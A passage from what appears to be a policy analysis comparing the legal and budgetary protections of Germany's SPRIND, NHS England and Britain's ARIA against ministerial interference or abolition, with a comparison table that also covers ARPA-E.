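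SPRIND had set up 14 of these subsidiaries. Berghäuser, Stolz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation der SPRIND GmbH*, judged them "rather unsuitable" for the purpose. The state owned each subsidiary, which worked under contract with a separate company owned by the inventors. This arrangement produced a research organisation with no commercial business, then complicated negotiations over who owned the technology.

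The Bundestag's *Gesetz über die Arbeitsweise der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023) records that members passed a law to loosen the rules on 17 November 2023. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, gave its consent four weeks later. The law, set out in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023), made several practical changes:

- SPRIND can buy up to 25% of a company without asking the government.
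- If it wants a larger share, the finance ministry has four weeks to object to a complete application. If the ministry says nothing, the law treats it as having agreed.
- The government can budget up to 30% of SPRIND's project money in a form that SPRIND can keep after the end of the year.
- SPRIND can pay people more than comparable federal employees if it has compelling reasons.

The research ministry kept the right to supervise how SPRIND does its job, as well as whether it obeys the law. Officials were to focus on procedures and value for money, but the ministry has an unlimited right to information, which is wider than the equivalent power over ARIA.

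Berghäuser and colleagues found that the law had significantly increased SPRIND's freedom, though they were writing only a year after it took effect. SPRIND has since grown busier. It had funded 314 projects by the end of April 2026, according to the federal government's answer to questions from members of the far-right AfD party (Bundesregierung, *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen*, 2026). It had decided not to continue with 172 of these because their breakthrough potential had not materialised. In the first quarter of 2026 it received 297 project proposals, almost three times its target, and by late May it had finished assessing only 123 of them. SPRIND's limited capacity now seems to slow it down at least as much as the ministries do.

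There is little evidence yet of economic success. Of 235 project teams surveyed, 162 replied, and half of those had earned some revenue. Together, the projects reported about €71 million for 2025, while SPRIND's budget in 2024 was about €220 million. Most of the projects are still at an early stage, and the government refused to calculate a financial return because it thought this would undervalue benefits that take many years to appear. That is reasonable for now, but the same argument could be used to excuse an agency that never produced anything.

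The evaluators thought it essential that SPRIND alone decide what to fund. They supported its freedom to work on any subject but saw a risk in it, because every politician can hope that an agency without a fixed mission will serve their favourite cause. Labour, by contrast, had wanted a mission for ARIA to give politicians more say. The research ministry had commissioned the evaluation, which makes its warnings about political interference more credible. Science Business' *Germany’s Sprind innovation agency* (2025) also reported lingering doubts about SPRIND's independence from politicians, even though the evaluation was positive overall.

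The 2023 law required a second evaluation, this one of the ministry's supervision. Officials and SPRIND's board had disagreed during the drafting about whether such supervision was needed, according to Fraunhofer ISI, the research institute that led the first evaluation. The AfD members quoted the second evaluation, finished in November 2025, as concluding that the supervision was dispensable because it had no recognisable benefit. In its reply, the government did not dispute this, but it did not promise to give up the power. It said the ministry and SPRIND were writing a paper on how to work together.

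The government has never used its right as owner to overrule SPRIND's supervisory board. It may not have needed to, because the research, economics and finance ministries each have a seat on the board.

### NHS England and the limits of a British statute

The Health Foundation, a research charity, describes NHS England as a 12-year experiment in running the health service at much greater arm's length from politicians. In March 2025 Keir Starmer and his health secretary, Wes Streeting, announced that they would abolish it, which Labour's manifesto had not proposed. Timmins writes in *Keir Starmer's decision to abolish NHS England is a high-risk strategy* that six weeks before the announcement, Streeting had been talking about closer working between his civil servants and NHS England.

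Starmer wanted to cut bureaucracy and bring the health service "back into democratic control". A serious argument for this is that voters blame ministers for long hospital waits, so it is odd for ministers to have a limited say in how hospitals run. But there is also a case for some operational independence. Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, warned that the service would "grind to a halt" without it.

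Because NHS England exists by statute, ministers needed a new Act to abolish it. They introduced the Health Bill on 14 May 2026, 14 months after announcing the abolition. In June, the minister Karin Smyth told the Commons committee on the bill that there was "substantial agreement about the central proposition" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* (2026)). The bill went to the House of Lords on 9 September, and peers were still considering amendments in committee on 24 November. It was not yet an Act on 26 November (UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026)). The government aims to finish the abolition by April 2027.

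Hoddinott reported in *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* that ministers had already made NHS England staff redundant and merged teams by the time the bill returned to the Commons. They planned to halve the workforce. He also described an organisation in limbo, with its leaders and those of the health department deadlocked over who should run hospitals and other services in future. Staff told him that Starmer's government had stopped making important decisions soon after the announcement. The statute delayed NHS England's legal abolition by about two years, but much of the damage to the organisation happened in that time.

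The change of prime minister did not save it either. Burnham had promised to move power away from central government, whereas the bill gives ministers more power over the health service. Collis (2026), writing for the trade union UNISON in *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, criticised the bill on similar grounds. But Burnham and his health secretary, Yvette Cooper, took it through its remaining Commons stages within two months of his taking office.

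Outside groups mostly criticised the details. The King's Fund's *Health Bill second reading MP briefing* (2026) warned that the bill could centralise power. The Nuffield Trust's *Abolished to perfection?*, written with the Institute for Government, pointed out that reorganisations of the health service had often failed to meet their goals. Yet Hoddinott, of the Institute for Government, thought it would be wrong to stop the abolition now. Few of the millions of people who care about the health service seem to have cared about its head office.

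The original bill would also have abolished a much smaller body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures in patient care, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes Health Bill*. In October 2026, while the bill was in the Lords, the government decided to preserve that body's current legal status (Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026)). Because abolishing it required an Act, people had time to change ministers' minds, though ministers did not have to listen.

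### Who pays, who can repeal and who objects

| | ARPA-E | SPRIND | NHS England | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Agency inside a department, created by Act | State-owned company with its own Act | Public body created by Act | Corporation with its own Act |
| Who decides its money | Congress, which can exceed the president's request | The Bundestag, which can amend the government's draft budget | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Ministers, with Parliament's approval |
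| Who can repeal its law | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without him | The Bundestag, with some power for the Bundesrat to resist | Parliament, where the government usually has a majority | Parliament, where the government usually has a majority |
| Main outside defenders | Universities, energy companies and laboratories | Inventors and start-ups | Few for the body itself | Research teams and some members of Parliament |
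| Position in late 2026 | Budget down 24%, with a further cut proposed | Growing, but still under ministry supervision | Abolition bill in the Lords | Budget due to grow |

ARPA-E's survival is only partly encouraging for ARIA, because Britain has no equivalent of an independent Congress. By a long-standing rule, the House of Commons can approve or reduce the spending that ministers request but cannot increase it. If Reynolds asked for half of ARIA's planned budget, MPs could protest but could not vote to restore the rest.

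GAO's finding would also have had no British counterpart, because the amounts Parliament approves are limits and a department may lawfully spend less. If DSIT had withheld £70 million of ARIA's money, ARIA might have had a good complaint under the promises in its framework agreement, but probably not a strong legal case.

Party loyalty also constrains British MPs more than members of Congress. Republicans in Congress could reject Trump's plan for ARPA-E without endangering his presidency. MPs who defeat their own party's main spending plans could bring down the government, and few would take that risk for an agency as small as ARIA.

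NHS England is therefore the better guide to what would happen if a British government with a solid majority decided to abolish ARIA. Before 2032 ministers would need an Act of Parliament, which would probably take a year or two. In the meantime they could not order ARIA to dismiss its staff, but they could stop paying for new programmes. Good programme directors would be unlikely to join an agency about to close.

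But ministers have much less reason to abolish ARIA than they had to abolish NHS England. Voters are unlikely to turn against a government because a research project failed. Even halving ARIA's running costs would save only about £12 million a year. Starmer could also argue that officials at the health department and NHS England were doing the same work, but no ministry has a large team duplicating ARIA's.

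ARIA's small size could also make it easier to abolish. Ministers can put the abolition of a minor body into a much larger bill, as they did with the Health Bill. A few clauses ending ARIA in a general bill on science and industry would take little parliamentary time, and MPs might concentrate on the more controversial parts. The reprieve for the safety investigators suggests that somebody might notice such clauses, but ARIA could be confident of this only if it had well-organised supporters.

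ARIA currently has fewer defenders than ARPA-E. Its research teams are concentrated in a few cities, and their universities depend far more on UKRI than on ARIA. If the Treasury threatened to cut both agencies, a vice-chancellor would probably defend UKRI first. ARPA-E had been making awards for about eight years when Trump first tried to close it. ARIA will have had about as long to produce successful companies and grateful researchers by 2032, when its ten-year protection ends.

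SPRIND offers the most practical lessons. Germany's government, like Britain's, depends on a parliamentary majority, and it chose to give up some of its control over the agency. The law would be harder to repeal than in Britain in one respect, because German governments are usually coalitions whose parties would have to agree. But the German state is SPRIND's sole shareholder and could probably use that position to wind up the company, so ARIA is better protected against closure.

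SPRIND has better protection than ARIA against an unhelpful finance ministry. If ARIA had been able to carry over 30% of its limit for 2025–26, it could have kept up to £55 million, more than enough to cover what it left unspent that year. The German four-week rule would also have helped in the weeks after DSIT's abolition, because an application for unusual spending would have succeeded automatically if nobody had dealt with it. Reynolds and the Treasury could include such a rule in a new framework agreement without legislation, although their successors could remove it just as easily.
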